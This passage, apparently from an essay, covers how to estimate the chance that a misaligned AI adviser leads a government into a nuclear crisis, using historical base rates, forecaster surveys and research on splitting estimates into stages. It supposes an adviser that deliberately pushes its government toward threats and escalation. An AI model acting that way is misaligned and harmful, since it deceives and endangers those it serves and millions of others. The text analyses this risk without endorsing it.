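| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Hellman used similar reasoning in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, written in 2020 for the National Research Council. He now prefers it to his four steps for making a first estimate. He rejected 10% a year because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving 60 years of mutual deterrence. He rejected 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale nuclear war. That left about 1%, by which he means anything from 0.3% to 3%. His argument against 10% is strong, but his argument against 0.1% is only an appeal to intuition, since we would expect decades without such a war if the risk were 0.1%. He reports that most of the roughly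 1,000 people he has informally polled agree with him on both points, but he chose the figures they were responding to.

The risk has also varied greatly from year to year. Baum and colleagues add that near misses suggest a higher rate than the bare count does, and that if a large nuclear war had happened, few people would be alive to study the record. But Bennett, a political scientist, points out that the list of known near misses is biased and incomplete because governments keep so much secret.

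The 1.2% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk from AI advisers. Governments had no such advisers for nearly all of those 81 years, so the future rate could be higher if advisers add a new danger. The 1.2% also covers every cause of nuclear use, and the part due to AI could be tiny. In addition, it measures nuclear use, whereas the AI chain ends in a nuclear crisis.

We can learn little about the chain from the nuclear record, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance in a given decade that a misaligned adviser makes the attempt, a 3.5% chance that the attempt leads to a crisis, and a 10% chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use. The result is 0.035% per decade, or 0.0035% a year, which is more than 300 times smaller than Laplace's figure. An estimate of the chain could be ten times too high or too low, and we could not detect the error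 in a record of this length.

The record is more useful for estimating what happens after the target event. Kroenig's list has 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, none of which led to nuclear use, so Laplace's formula gives a 1/22 (4.5%) chance of nuclear use in the next one. Anyone who thinks an AI-made crisis would probably end in nuclear use has to explain why it would be so much more dangerous than those 20. It might be, if the adviser kept pushing for escalation.

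Forecasters have also given direct estimates. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Both are below Laplace's 1.2%, as expected, because a single nuclear strike might kill far fewer than 10 million people. The fivefold gap between the two groups shows that even the background risk is very uncertain. The question covers war from any cause, so the answers don't show how much of the risk the forecasters attributed to AI.

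### Whether splitting a question helps

People who favor estimating in stages assume that we judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. Psychologists have tested this mostly with quantities, not probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten problems, such as estimating the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some estimated the answer directly, and others estimated several components and multiplied them. The table gives the typical factor by which individual answers were too high or too low for six of the problems.

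| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question into parts improved estimates for five of the six problems with answers in the millions or more, and worsened them for three of the four with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong put the gain for the large quantities at about twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them instead gives a median gain of about fourfold.

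The worst failure, on Argentine immigrants, is the most relevant to the nuclear chain. People were as unsure about each part as about the total, and their errors in the parts were not independent. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With five such components, the product would be about two and a half times the true value. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a problem only when people can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also suggests splitting the problem in several ways and comparing the results.

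In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no benefit from splitting an estimate into components. They asked people about uncertain quantities from almanacs and had them give a range of values with probabilities attached. One group judged each quantity directly, another used components that the experimenters had chosen, and a third chose its own. Neither the accuracy of the middle estimates nor the calibration of the ranges differed significantly between groups. But people who judged directly tended to guess too low, while those who used components tended to guess too high. So splitting a problem can replace one bias with another, and the new bias may be an overestimate, not the underestimate that critics of long chains expect.

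Evidence on probabilities is scarcer. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and they changed less when students repeated the questionnaire. This method resembles estimating the nuclear chain separately for a highly capable and a less capable AI and then averaging the results, but the study didn't test multiplying the probabilities of five stages that must all succeed.

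A forum review, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, looked for tests of splitting a forecasting question into parts and found hardly any. It quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research which warns that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out. The review at first reached a more negative conclusion, but its title was changed after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was equally weak. It also proposes an experiment, lasting less than a day, in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each of about 70 questions, some split into parts and some not.

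The nuclear chain only partly meets the conditions for splitting. Its probability is small and very uncertain, which favours splitting, and some stages have a record to learn from. But few people can judge P(A|T) better than the whole scenario, and their errors at different stages are probably correlated. An estimator should therefore split the problem in more than one way.

### A procedure for the nuclear chain

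The following steps combine the corrections that the chain needs.

1. Fix the target event and the period. State whether mistakes count as well as misalignment, and whether the estimate assumes that a misaligned AI already has the post and makes the attempt.
2. Estimate in two broad steps before looking at the five stages. A good place to divide the chain is after the trigger, where it passes from the AI's own government to the rival. Ask how likely the adviser is to bring its government to the point of making a threatening move, and then how likely such a move is to end in a nuclear crisis.
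3. Estimate the five stages. Before giving each conditional probability, write down what the earlier successes would probably have revealed, such as an unusually capable AI. Record the stand-alone probability as well.
4. Vary the common cause. Recalculate with the AI's capability affecting none of the stages, some of them and all of them.
5. Add other routes, counting only the cases that the earlier routes missed.
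6. Report a range, and name the assumption behind each end of it.

In the version of the running example where high capability raises the probability of every stage, 1,320 of 10,000 imaginary cases, or 13.2%, pass the trigger stage. About 350 of those, or 26.5%, reach a nuclear crisis. These numbers are illustrative. Multiplying the two percentages gives 3.5%, the same as the five-stage calculation. The results must match because both come from the same cases, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right. The two-step check tests whether the estimator would have given figures close to 13.2% and 26.5% if asked the two broad questions first.

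If capability affects only the first three stages, the answer to the first question is still 13.2%, but the answer to the second is 6%. An estimator who thinks that about one threatening move in four would end in a nuclear crisis would get close to 3.5% for the whole chain, and one who thinks about one in seventeen would get close to 0.79%. The clashes between India and Pakistan support the lower answer. Someone whose direct answer to the second question was 10% would get 1.3% for the whole chain.

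Other routes then change the range. Suppose, as before, that when the rival does not respond militarily, a government still hastily considers using nuclear weapons 5% of the time, however capable the AI is.

| Effect of high capability | First three stages | Last two stages | All five | With the route that needs no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the stages are independent | 6% | 6% | 0.36% | 0.57% |
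| Raises the first three and halves the last two | 13.2% | 2.3% | 0.30% | 0.85% |
| Raises the first three | 13.2% | 6% | 0.79% | 1.3% |
| Raises all five | 13.2% | 26.5% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The extra route adds most where a military reply is least likely, so it raises the low results by much more than the high one. Adding it reduces the ratio of the highest result to the lowest from almost twelve to less than seven.

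With these inputs, the estimator would report a range of about 0.6% to 3.8%, and 1.3% for the version that seems easiest to defend. The low end assumes that the stages are independent, and the high end assumes that a capable adviser also makes the rival more likely to hit back. The 5% is as much a guess as the other inputs. Raising it to 20% would double the 1.3% to 2.6%, so an estimator has as much reason to study how governments behave when a rival doesn't reply as how capable the adviser is.
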